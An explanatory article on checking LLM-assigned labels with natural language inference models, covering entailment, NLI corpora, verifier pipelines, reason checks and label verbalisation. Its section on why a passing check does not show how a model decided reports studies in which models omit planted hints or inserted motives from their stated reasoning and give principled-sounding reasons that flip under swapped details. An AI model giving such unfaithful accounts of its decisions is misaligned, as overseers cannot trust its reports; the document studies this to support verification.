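# Checking LLM classifications with natural language inference

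## What natural language inference is and how it can check a classification

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of taking one statement (the premise) as true and deciding whether a second (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers developed the task mainly to measure how well computers handle meaning, but it can also help check classifications. Companies and researchers now use large language models to sort complaints, incident reports and chat logs into categories, and the models get some of the labels wrong. A second model trained on NLI can test whether the text, or the reason the first model gave, supports each label. A person or a program can then deal with the labels that fail.

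*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes an example from the instructions given to the people who wrote its sentence pairs. The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses show the three possible relations.

- "There are animals outdoors" follows from the caption. This relation is entailment.
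- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the caption leaves it open. The relation is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment. This is contradiction.

The neutral relation deserves the most attention when checking labels, because a wrong label often fits the topic of a text without being supported by it.

### What counts as following

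In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. NLI uses a looser, common-sense standard, which *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes from logical entailment. The looser standard goes back to Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first public contest on the task for the European research network PASCAL. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they define entailment by what people would typically infer from a text. In one of their examples, the text is a news sentence about an airport shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers concede that he could have died of his wounds in 1994, but they still count the pair as entailment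 because the context suggests 1993.

When judging entailment, readers may use background knowledge to get from the premise to the hypothesis. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues) adds that this knowledge alone must not entail the hypothesis. For example, a complaint about a late refund does not entail "Paris is in France", even though that statement is true. The same rule keeps a label check from passing a label merely because it would be plausible for most texts of that sort.

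A standard based on readers' judgements also reflects their disagreements. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 56,951 pairs. At least three of the five matched for about 98% of the pairs, but all five matched for only 58.3%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral. People evidently find it easier to recognise a contradiction than to tell entailment from neutral, and a filter that looks for support has to make that harder distinction.

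### The pairs that models learn from

Models learn the standard from large collections of pairs that people have written and labelled. Bowman and colleagues built one such collection, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 pairs. Workers saw a photo's caption without the photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

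Captions describe visible scenes, so they seldom involve beliefs, dates or obligations. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the exercise with sentences from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. It also showed how much a model's accuracy can depend on its training data. One neural network scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 60.7% on the same test after training on MultiNLI alone.

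The third of the widely used collections, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), was built by having people try to fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target relation and asked for a hypothesis that the model would misjudge. After every attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities for the three relations and could try again. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model. Three rounds against successively stronger models produced 162,865 training pairs. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 92.6% on the SNLI test but only 31.1% on the ANLI test, where random guessing gets 33%. Adding ANLI and a set of fact-checking pairs to its training raised its ANLI score to 53.7%.

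### From a pair to three probabilities

A typical NLI model reads the premise and the hypothesis together, as one input, and computes a raw score for each of the three relations. A function called softmax turns the raw scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 23.17. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The entailment score is the first of these, the model's probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.

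A filter usually needs only the entailment score. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) uses this score as its measure of confidence in an answer, and when it accepts or rejects answers outright, it rejects both neutral and contradiction. This loses some information, because an entailment score of 0.1 can mean either that the premise doesn't address the claim or that it contradicts it. A person reviewing rejected labels may want to know which.

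### The two-stage pipeline

A filter for classifications puts two models in a row.

1. The first-stage model reads a text, assigns a label and, where the user asks for one, states a reason.
2. A program turns this output into a premise and a hypothesis.
3. The NLI model, here called the verifier, computes an entailment score for the pair.
4. The program compares the score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the label stands. If it falls short, the program drops the label, flags it for a person or asks the first-stage model to try again.

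A customer-service log might contain this record: "The assistant told the customer the refund had been sent. No refund was issued." The first-stage model correctly labels it "false statement to a customer" and gives the reason "The assistant said the refund had gone out, but the company never issued one." The program uses the reason as the premise and writes the label out as a hypothesis, "The assistant made a false statement to a customer." (A later section covers how the wording of the hypothesis affects the score.) A reader who accepts the reason would also accept the hypothesis, so a good verifier should return a high score.

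Suppose the model had assigned the same label but given the reason "The assistant talked to the customer about a refund." This is true of the record, but someone who knew only this sentence could not conclude that anybody had said anything false, so the pair of reason and label is neutral. The filter would reject the prediction even though the label is right. That is a loss if the user only wants right labels, but not if the user also wants sound reasons for them. The filter could instead test the reason against the text, or the label directly against the text.

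Even to accept the good reason, the verifier has to combine what the assistant said with what the company did. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit entailments, which a text states more or less outright, from implied ones, which take a further step of reasoning or world knowledge. In one example, a shopper who forgot his bag grumbles that he must buy one, which implies that the shop doesn't give bags away. A model trained on SNLI recognised 94.3% of the explicit entailments in the paper's test and 50.0% of the implied ones. Training on MultiNLI gave 96.5% and 52.8%, and training on ANLI gave 98.3% and 71.4%. Labels such as "false statement" name a judgement that the text itself may never state, so the figures for implied entailments are probably more relevant to them.

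### From filtering answers to sorting texts

Researchers began using entailment as a filter soon after the contests started. Harabagiu and Hickl (2006), in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, started from a system that answered factual questions with a ranked list of candidates. Their entailment component removed each candidate that failed its test against the question, and the system returned the best remaining one. Accuracy rose from 32.0% to 44.1% on questions whose expected type of answer the system could identify, and from 30.6% to 39.5% on the others. The entailment component had scored only about 75% in that year's PASCAL contest, so a mediocre verifier can evidently still help. However, this system could replace a rejected answer with another candidate, while a label filter often has no replacement for a rejected label.

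Harabagiu and Hickl compared an answer with the question. The *Answer Validation Exercise*, a contest run by the Spanish distance-learning university UNED, was closer to the present pipeline because systems had to decide whether an answer was correct according to a supporting text. Chen and colleagues later applied the idea with neural models, turning each question and its proposed answer into a statement to use as the hypothesis. The premise was the sentence containing the answer, rewritten to make sense on its own. One question asked who plays the bad guy in the series *The Good Place*. The answering system correctly named Ted Danson, but the verifier rejected the answer because the passage never mentions that his character is the bad guy, and the unhelpful refund reason fails in the same way.

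NLI models can also classify text directly. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used the text as the premise and wrote each candidate label as a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". The method picks the label with the strongest support and needs no labelled examples for the new task. A combination of three such models picked the right one of ten topics 45.7% of the time, against 10.0% for always choosing the same topic. A model trained on Wikipedia categories did better on topics, with 52.1%, but worse on emotions and on emergency needs such as water or shelter. *BTZSC* (2026) still includes the NLI approach in its comparison of several families of models on 22 English datasets for classification without task-specific examples.

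An NLI classifier compares all the labels and chooses one, whereas an NLI check tests a single label that another model has already chosen and can only keep or reject it. The check cannot find a case that the first model missed, but it can catch a wrong label, which survives only if both models err on the same text. The check is therefore more useful when the two models make different errors, and adds little if both tend to get the same phrasing wrong.

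### Precision, recall and coverage

Three measures describe how a filter affects a set of labels. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that receive their label. Coverage is the share of predictions that the filter lets through.

Suppose a log contains 500 false statements to customers. The first-stage model assigns the label 600 times, correctly in 400 cases and incorrectly in 200, and misses the other 100 false statements. The table's two rates for the filter come from Chen and colleagues, whose verifier, trained on MultiNLI, accepted 82.5% of correct answers to answerable questions and rejected 78.5% of the answers a system proposed for unanswerable ones. The rates for labels will not be exactly the same as those for answers, so the result is only an illustration.

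| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 400 | 330 |
| Wrong labels | 200 | 43 |
| All labels | 600 | 373 |
| True cases without the label | 100 | 170 |
| Precision | 400/600 = 67% | 330/373 = 88% |
| Recall | 400/500 = 80% | 330/500 = 66% |
| Coverage | 600/600 = 100% | 373/600 = 62% |

Precision rises by 21 points and recall falls by 14. Such a filter cannot raise recall unless rejected texts are classified again, because it only removes labels.

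Coverage depends partly on the chosen threshold, since a stricter one accepts fewer predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore report results at fixed levels of coverage. When their question-answering system answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 81.6. Adding a verifier to the confidence estimate raised it to 87.1. That verifier was trained on pairs made from question-answering data as well as standard NLI data. Verifiers trained only on standard NLI data did poorly at ranking answers on their own.

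A filter's precision depends as much on the mixture of right and wrong labels it receives as on the verifier. Bentivogli and colleagues describe a contest in which entailment systems checked facts that other programs had extracted from documents. The organisers inserted each fact into templates such as "X comes from Y", and the systems judged whether the cited document supported the resulting statement. Only 6.42% of the 23,998 test items were correct. The best general-purpose filter raised precision to 11.79% and kept 49.14% of the correct facts, with a coverage of about 27%. Even with the acceptance rates used in the table, a filter would reach a precision of only 21% on these items, because wrong facts outnumbered correct ones by more than fourteen to one.

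## Deciding what the check should establish

The filter in the refund example compared only the stated reason with the label. It rejected a correct label because the reason was unhelpful, and it would have accepted an invented reason because it didn't use the customer-service record. When a prediction comes with a stated reason, a filter can test three different pairs: the classified text and the reason, the classified text and the label, or the reason and the label.

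- The text-to-reason check uses the classified text as the premise and the reason as the hypothesis. It tests whether the reason is true of the text.
- The reason-to-label check uses the reason as the premise and the written-out label as the hypothesis. It tests whether someone who knew only the reason would accept the label.
- The text-to-label check uses the text as the premise and the label as the hypothesis, and leaves the reason out.

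### Four reasons for one label

The refund record reads "The assistant told the customer the refund had been sent. No refund was issued." Its label, "false statement to a customer", is correct. The table shows what a perfect verifier would return for each of four reasons the model might give for that label.

| Stated reason | Text-to-reason | Reason-to-label | Text-to-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: "The assistant said the refund had gone out, but the company never issued one." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
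| Invented: "The assistant said the customer's account was closed, but it was still open." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Irrelevant: "The assistant talked to the customer about a refund." | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Repeats the label: "The assistant told the customer something untrue." | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the text-to-reason check catches the invented reason, and only the reason-to-label check catches the irrelevant one. The text-to-label check passes all four because the label is right whichever reason is given. No check catches the reason that repeats the label.

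If the second sentence of the record were "The money arrived the next morning" and the model still assigned the label, the label would be wrong and the text-to-label check would fail in every row. The text-to-reason check would fail for every reason except the irrelevant one, including the reason that repeats the label. The reason-to-label column would not change, because the reasons and the label would be the same as before. A reason-to-label check alone therefore can't distinguish a right label from a wrong one unless the model gives worse reasons when it is wrong.

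### Why two passes should mean a right label

When the text is accurate, any reason given for a wrong label must fail the text-to-reason check, the reason-to-label check, or both. If the text entails the reason, the reason is true, and if that reason entails the label, the label is true too.

In formal logic this argument has no exceptions. With ordinary language and an imperfect verifier, it can break in three places.

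The reason may be false, especially if the filter runs only the reason-to-label check. Even if the filter also checks the reason against the text, the verifier can pass a reason that the text doesn't support. The record may also be mistaken. If it shows that no refund was issued but the accounts department sent one, all three checks will pass a wrong label.

The step from reason to label may also depend on an unstated assumption. For example, the reason "The assistant said the refund would arrive by Friday, but it arrived on Monday" supports the label "false statement" only if a broken promise counts as a false statement. The user's labelling rules may settle this, but a verifier that sees only the reason and the label has to rely on everyday usage.

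People often leave out such assumptions. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated samples of human-written explanations into formal logic and checked whether the expected answer followed. The samples came from three collections that researchers use as models of good reasoning. On average, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid arguments. The largest group, 26.00% of the total, needed only a reasonable extra premise to become valid. For instance, one explanation about bean plants left out the premise that something affected by a change in its environment is affected by its environment. An NLI model applies a looser standard than strict logic and should accept an explanation with an omission like this one. But it may also accept an explanation that depends on an assumption the user's definition of the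 label rules out.

Finally, chaining two reasonable inferences can lead to an unreasonable conclusion. Suppose the record is "The assistant said the refund had been sent and would take five days. Two days later the customer complained that no money had arrived." The model gives the reason "The assistant said the refund had been sent, but the customer did not receive it." A reader of the record would probably accept that reason as a description of the complaint. Someone who knew only the reason might well conclude that the assistant had said something false. A reader of the whole record wouldn't, because the refund was not due for another three days, a detail the reason omits. This can happen because everyday inferences, unlike strictly valid ones, can fail when information is added. A text-to-label check can catch the error because its premise still includes the five-day wait.

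### How much two passes are worth

Suppose 100 predictions have passed both the text-to-reason and the reason-to-label check, and that each kind of pass is right 90% of the time among them. Then the text fails to support the reason in 10 predictions, and the reason fails to support the label in 10. If these are 20 different predictions, 80 are left with no fault. If they are the same 10, 90 are left. In general,

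$$P(\text{both right}) \geq P(\text{first right}) + P(\text{second right}) - 1,$$

which here gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the lower bound of 80% needs no such assumption. At 95% for each pass, the bound is 90%.

The bound counts predictions in which both steps hold. More of the labels may be right, since a right label can come with a bad reason. Fewer may be right if the reasoning depends on unstated assumptions or the inferences don't chain. The 90% must also apply to the predictions that passed both checks, which a verifier's accuracy on a public test set doesn't measure.

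If 90% of the labels that passed a text-to-label check were right, a single comparison would leave 90 right labels out of every 100 that passed. Someone who only wants right labels therefore benefits from checking through the reason only if that makes verification easier. It might, because NLI models handle explicit entailments much better than implied ones, and a good reason can state the missing step. Someone who will read or publish the reasons needs both checks that involve them anyway.

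### An early trial of the two reason checks

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) measured how well each property of a reason predicts a right answer. The models it tested are long out of date, so their accuracy levels are only of historical interest, but the difference between the two checks still matters.

The study used three sets of 250 test questions. In the synthetic set, each question has a context of eight short sentences, such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student". If the question is "Who hangs out with a student?", the proper reason consists of those two sentences, which lead to the answer, Mary. A harder set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, with misleading passages added. The third came from e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to SNLI pairs, so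 each label was one of the three NLI relations. The worked examples in the prompt gave the answer either before or after the reason.

Ye and Durrett then asked whether the reason was grounded, meaning that the text supported it, and whether the reason supported the answer. The text-to-reason and reason-to-label checks address these two questions. They could answer both with simple rules on the synthetic set, and they judged the other reasons by hand. On e-SNLI they judged only whether the reason supported the answer, because many reasons there relied on general knowledge that could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the text.

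On the synthetic set, when OpenAI's InstructGPT gave its answer before its reason, the reason supported the answer in 95.2% of cases but was grounded in only 51.6%. Grounding matched correctness in 89.6% of cases, meaning that either the answer was right and the reason grounded, or the answer was wrong and the reason ungrounded. Support for the answer matched correctness in only 57.2%.

We can also use these figures to calculate the precision a filter would have achieved. If $A$ is the share of right answers, $P$ the share of reasons that pass a check and $M$ the share of matches, the share of predictions that are right and also pass is $(A + P + M - 1)/2$. For grounding, this is (0.548 + 0.516 + 0.896 − 1)/2 = 0.48. Dividing by the 0.516 that pass gives a precision of 93%. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for the other results.

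| InstructGPT's task | Right answers | Grounded reasons | Reasons that support the answer | Precision if only grounded reasons pass | Precision if only supporting reasons pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 93% | 56% |
| Synthetic, reason first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 67% | 71% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 73% | 63% |
| HotpotQA, reason first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 76% | 67% |
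| e-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | not judged | 98.8% | not judged | 62% |

The first row is what we would expect from the argument about two passes. If a model gives a wrong answer and then writes a reason that supports it, the reason must contain a mistake. The text-to-reason check finds that mistake, but nearly every reason passes the reason-to-label check.

The e-SNLI row shows this most clearly. Only 3 of the 250 reasons failed to support the label, while 95 labels were wrong. Even if all three reasons had belonged to wrong labels, rejecting those labels would have raised precision from 62.0% to 62.8%.

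The pattern was weaker when InstructGPT wrote the reason first. On the synthetic set, support for the answer then matched correctness slightly more often than grounding did, in 68.8% of cases against 66.5%. More than a third of the reasons no longer supported the answer, so a check for support could now reject some cases. On HotpotQA, grounding still matched correctness more often, at 80.0% against 68.4% for support. A later model, text-davinci-002, was much more accurate on the synthetic set, and grounding again matched correctness more often than support, whether the reason or the answer came first. With the reason first, the figures were 91.2% for grounding and 84.8% for support.

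These judgements came from people and exact rules, and an NLI model would make more mistakes. The results still favour the text-to-reason check when a filter can run only one of the two checks, especially if the first-stage model gives its label before its reason.

Asking for the reason first can change the labels, so it is not always a good way around this problem. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested both orders on Chinese-language tasks that included topic and stance classification. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on both labels and reasons, writing the reason first lowered the average score from 70.5 to 64.1. In a 7-billion-parameter model without such training, it raised the average from 62.9 to 64.1.

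#### From judging reasons to correcting answers

Ye and Durrett also used grounding to choose between answers. On the synthetic set, they went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and chose the first with a grounded reason. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. As with Harabagiu and Hickl's system, much of the benefit comes from having another answer to fall back on.

Exact matching was impossible on the other two sets, so the researchers measured what share of the reason's words also appeared in the text. They fed this score and the model's own probabilities into a calibrator, a very small model that learns to adjust the probabilities. On e-SNLI, with 128 labelled examples, this calibrator reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for a calibrator that used the probabilities alone and 59.4% for the uncorrected model. On HotpotQA, they used the calibrator to rank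 answers by confidence. With 64 labelled examples, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is higher when the most confident answers are the right ones, rose from 64.4 to 68.8.

Word overlap is a crude substitute for entailment because a single wrong number barely changes it. In one HotpotQA reason, for example, a manga series had 64 chapters instead of the 24 given in the passage. Ye and Durrett suggested that a strong enough entailment model should do better, but they didn't test one.

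#### Newer evidence on wrong labels

More recent models still give different reasons for right and wrong labels, although the difference is smaller. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Simple classifiers, trained separately, identified the words in each text that counted for or against a label. On the news stories, DeepSeek-R1's reasons for right labels included 54.2% of the strongest supporting words and 15.7% of the strongest opposing words, compared with 41.3% and 29.4% for wrong labels.

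Part of this gap may come from the method, because Patil's detailed description scores words for or against the label that the simple classifier chose. When DeepSeek-R1 disagrees with that classifier, its reason will naturally include words that count against the classifier's choice. The results also suggest that the text-to-reason check can miss errors, since a reason based on opposing words in the text can be true and still lead to the wrong label. A filter needs the reason-to-label or text-to-label check to catch these errors. A trial of ZARA, a method covered later, likewise found that plausible reasons tend to come with correct answers.

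### Reasons that restate the label

A reason that only repeats the label always passes the reason-to-label check, since every statement entails itself. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the reason reveals the label without explaining it. People also write reasons like this. Of the e-SNLI explanations that Valentino and colleagues examined, 31.37% were valid arguments with superfluous premises, and many of these just repeated the conclusion.

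If leakage makes the reason a restatement of the label, the text-to-reason check becomes a text-to-label check, and the reason-to-label check adds nothing. The filter can still reject wrong labels, but it no longer gives the user any evidence about the quality of the reasons.

A good reason also reveals the label. Anyone who reads that the assistant announced a refund the company never issued can guess "false statement". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts a reason as leaking if an observer model can predict the label from the reason alone. By that definition, about 85% of the human-written reasons in one question-answering collection leaked, as did about 97% of those in e-SNLI. A reason passes the reason-to-label check under nearly the same condition, so a filter can't simply throw out every reason that leaks.

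#### Measures that discount leakage

Hase and colleagues' measure, LAS, asks how much the reason helps an observer who already has the text. For each example it subtracts the observer's success without the reason (1 or 0) from its success with the reason. It averages these differences separately for leaking and non-leaking reasons, and then gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

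The equal weighting stops leaking reasons from dominating the score when there are many of them. But at e-SNLI's rate of leakage, the 3 reasons in every 100 that don't leak determine half of the score. If every reason leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each reason with an empty one, a sentence that just joins the input and the label. For the refund record, this might be "The record about the refund shows a false statement to a customer." One model predicts the label from the empty reason $b$, and another from $b$ together with the actual reason $r$. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the label $y$:

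$$\text{REV} = \log p(y \mid r, b) - \log p(y \mid b)$$

If the actual reason raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A reason that only repeats the label should leave the probability unchanged and score 0. REV can be positive for a wrong label if the reason supports that label and adds something new, so it doesn't measure whether the label is right.

REV works poorly when the empty reason already makes the label certain, because then no reason can add anything. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead train a small, simple model to predict labels from reasons alone. Such a model tends to pick up words that give away the label rather than follow an argument, so they find the words it relies on most. They then create versions of each reason in which those words fit other labels, and train the final evaluator on all the versions so that it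 learns to ignore the giveaways. The score is how much the rest of the reason helps to predict the label.

The comparison used yes-or-no questions that need several facts to answer. A sensible measure should give similar scores to the two rows with real facts, and much lower scores to the other two rows. The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Kind of reason | LAS | REV | RORA |
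|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in one sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA produces the correct order here. REV did much better on multiple-choice questions whose answers changed from one question to the next, because the bare answer then revealed less. Labelling tasks are closer to the yes-or-no case, since they normally use the same few labels throughout. RORA's scores also agreed better with human ratings of individual reasons, although the correlation was only moderate (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV).

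None of these measures replaces the text-to-reason check. Jiang and colleagues say that RORA does not directly address whether a reason is factual. The measures also need models trained on many examples with labels and reasons, so they are better suited to comparing prompts than to filtering individual predictions.

Simpler precautions are easier to add to a filter. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) told their models not to reveal or hint at the label in an explanation. A labelling prompt can include the same instruction, along with a request for the specific facts that justify the label. A program can also run the reason-to-label check in reverse, with the label as the premise and the reason as the hypothesis. By the definition of entailment, if the label entails the whole reason, the reason adds nothing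 to it. For example, "The assistant made a false statement to a customer" entails "The assistant told the customer something untrue", but it doesn't entail that the company never issued a refund. How reliably a given verifier detects this needs to be tested.

### Why a pass does not show how the model decided

Suppose an earlier reviewer had written "probably a false statement" at the top of the refund record, and the first-stage model copied that judgement. When asked for a reason, the model gives the sound one about the missing refund. The reason is true and supports the label, so it passes every check, but it lacks faithfulness because it doesn't describe what led the model to the label.

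This is harmless if the reader only wants correct labels with good arguments for them. But someone who reads the reasons to find out whether the model relies on the right evidence would be misled into expecting it to do equally well on records without the reviewer's note.

Experiments with planted hints measure how often models leave such influences out of their written reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, or that the model had chosen it before. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had very probably influenced it. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The rate was 35.5% for hints about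 the model's own earlier answer.

The exact rates depend heavily on the method. Judging the same cases in a different way gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young set out to extend earlier tests with the same six kinds of hint, which had found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit and the judging more lenient.

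For a label filter, the more important result is that reasoning models mention the hint more often in the reasoning they write before answering than in the answer itself. A rough keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The stated reason usually comes from the answer, so a filter that receives only that reason may never get the part that mentions the real influence.

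*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, inserting a motive into the model's reasoning. In one example, the inserted motive is to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The experiment then tests whether the model will disclose the motive and, as the title indicates, models won't.

A model's stated reasons are still some evidence about how it decides, though. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other models tried to predict the tested model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its stated reason and then with it. Seeing the reasons removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. These reasons also helped more than reasons written by other models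 that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But 5–15% of the reasons were so misleading that every predicting model got the second case wrong.

One of the misleading reasons would have passed a reason-to-label check. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which supports that choice. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

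Only the second case exposed the problem, since nothing was wrong with the first reason or its link to the choice. The same approach works for labels. If the stated reason is that the company never issued a refund, the user can change the record so that it did, remove any other sign of a false statement, and run the first-stage model again. The missing refund can't have decided the label if the label stays the same. A different label would show that the model did respond to that fact, though it may have responded to other things as well. These control tests on the user's own data belong with the testing of the filter. They require new runs of the first-stage model, whereas the three entailment checks need only the text, label and reason from the original run.

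## Turning a prediction into a premise and a hypothesis

All three checks compare one statement with another, but a label such as "false statement to a customer" is a phrase. A phrase is neither true nor false, so no text can entail it. Someone has to turn the label into a sentence and decide what to compare it with, which takes five steps.

1. Write down what the label means, including what it excludes.
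2. Write one or more full sentences that are true when the label applies and false or unsupported when it doesn't.
3. Choose the text that will serve as the premise.
4. Replace pronouns and supply any context that the premise or hypothesis lacks.
5. Try several wordings on texts whose correct labels are known.

The user settles the wording once per label, but a program has to prepare the premise and its context for every prediction.

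### Writing the label as a sentence

The usual method is a template with a gap for the label. *BTZSC* uses "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is {label}". The fixed part states how the label relates to the text, and its wording can greatly affect the results. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a test that asked a language model, LLaDA, a separate question about each label and varied only the wording. On Reuters news articles, the micro-averaged score rose from 60.6 with "express {}?" to 80.5 with "main topic of article is {}?". More specific wording didn't always help. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, "violation of {}?" scored 40.6, while "express {}?" scored 48.8.

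If a filter also checks the model's reasons, the hypothesis should describe the event rather than the document. "The assistant made a false statement to a customer" works whether the premise is the record or the model's reason, but "This record describes a false statement" makes little sense when the premise is the reason.

Researchers call this step label verbalisation. Some of the most detailed work on it comes from relation extraction, the task of finding how two named things in a text are related. In *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Sainz, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2021) used the text as the premise and wrote hypothesis templates for each relation. For a date of birth, the templates were "X's birthday is on Y" and "X was born on Y". The person writing the templates spent less than 15 minutes on each relation and tested candidates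 on the one or two examples in the task's guidelines, looking for high entailment scores. Each relation had one to eight templates, with an average of two.

The score for a relation $r$ is the highest entailment score among its templates $T_r$, provided that the two names are of the right kind:

$$P_r = \delta_r \cdot \max_{t \in T_r} P(\text{text entails } t)$$

$\delta_r$ is 1 if the relation allows names of these kinds and 0 if it doesn't. "X was born in Y" can therefore serve for both city and country of birth, because the kind of place distinguishes them. The more specific "X was born in the city of Y" had very low recall, probably because writers rarely specify that a place is a city. A label filter can use known facts in the same way. If the log records no customer in a conversation, the program can reject the label "false statement to a customer" without running the verifier.

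With no training examples for the task, the best NLI model reached an F1 of 57.8. Using about two examples per relation to set the threshold raised the best F1 to 62.8.

### Matching the sentence to the definition

The refund record reads "The assistant told the customer the refund had been sent. No refund was issued." It entails "The assistant made a false statement to a customer", but not "The assistant deceived the customer". Deception requires intent, and the record would be the same if the assistant had relied on a faulty payment system. A good verifier should therefore label the second pair neutral. The hypothesis "The assistant discussed a refund with the customer" is entailed but too weak, because it also follows from many records that contain no false statement.

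The right hypothesis depends on what the user means by the label. If the category is called "deception" but the guidelines include honest mistakes, the hypothesis should still use "made a false statement". If the guidelines require intent, the filter correctly rejects the label.

Many labelling schemes leave such questions open. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned documents whose creators never published definitions of its 16 categories. By Larson and Leach's own criteria, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Even written guidelines can omit what their writers take for granted. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a scheme for classifying statements about European summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is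 perfect and 0 is chance, but independent coders who had only the published guidelines reached about 0.43. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) also lists unstated conventions among the reasons a general-purpose classifier can do worse than methods built for a particular dataset.

An exclusion missing from a definition is especially hard to notice. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates labelling with a definition of "protest" that doesn't exclude violent events. People and language models that use this definition both count violent events as protests, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal the mistake. A verifier whose hypothesis comes from the same definition wouldn't catch the mistake either.

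The first-stage model may also ignore the definition it is given. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paired each label with another label's definition, so that "rally" might come with the definition of a march. On reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 10.75% of cases and kept to the original labels in 55.8%. Mistral-7B is small and old, and real guidelines don't mismatch labels and definitions like this, but the result is still a good reason to base the hypothesis on the definition rather than the label's name. If both models rely on the name's everyday meaning, the check won't catch cases where the user means something else.

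### Splitting compound labels and long definitions

A definition often contains several conditions. If the user puts them all in one hypothesis, the premise has to support every one, including conditions that the text never mentions. It is usually better to test each condition separately and combine the results in the program.

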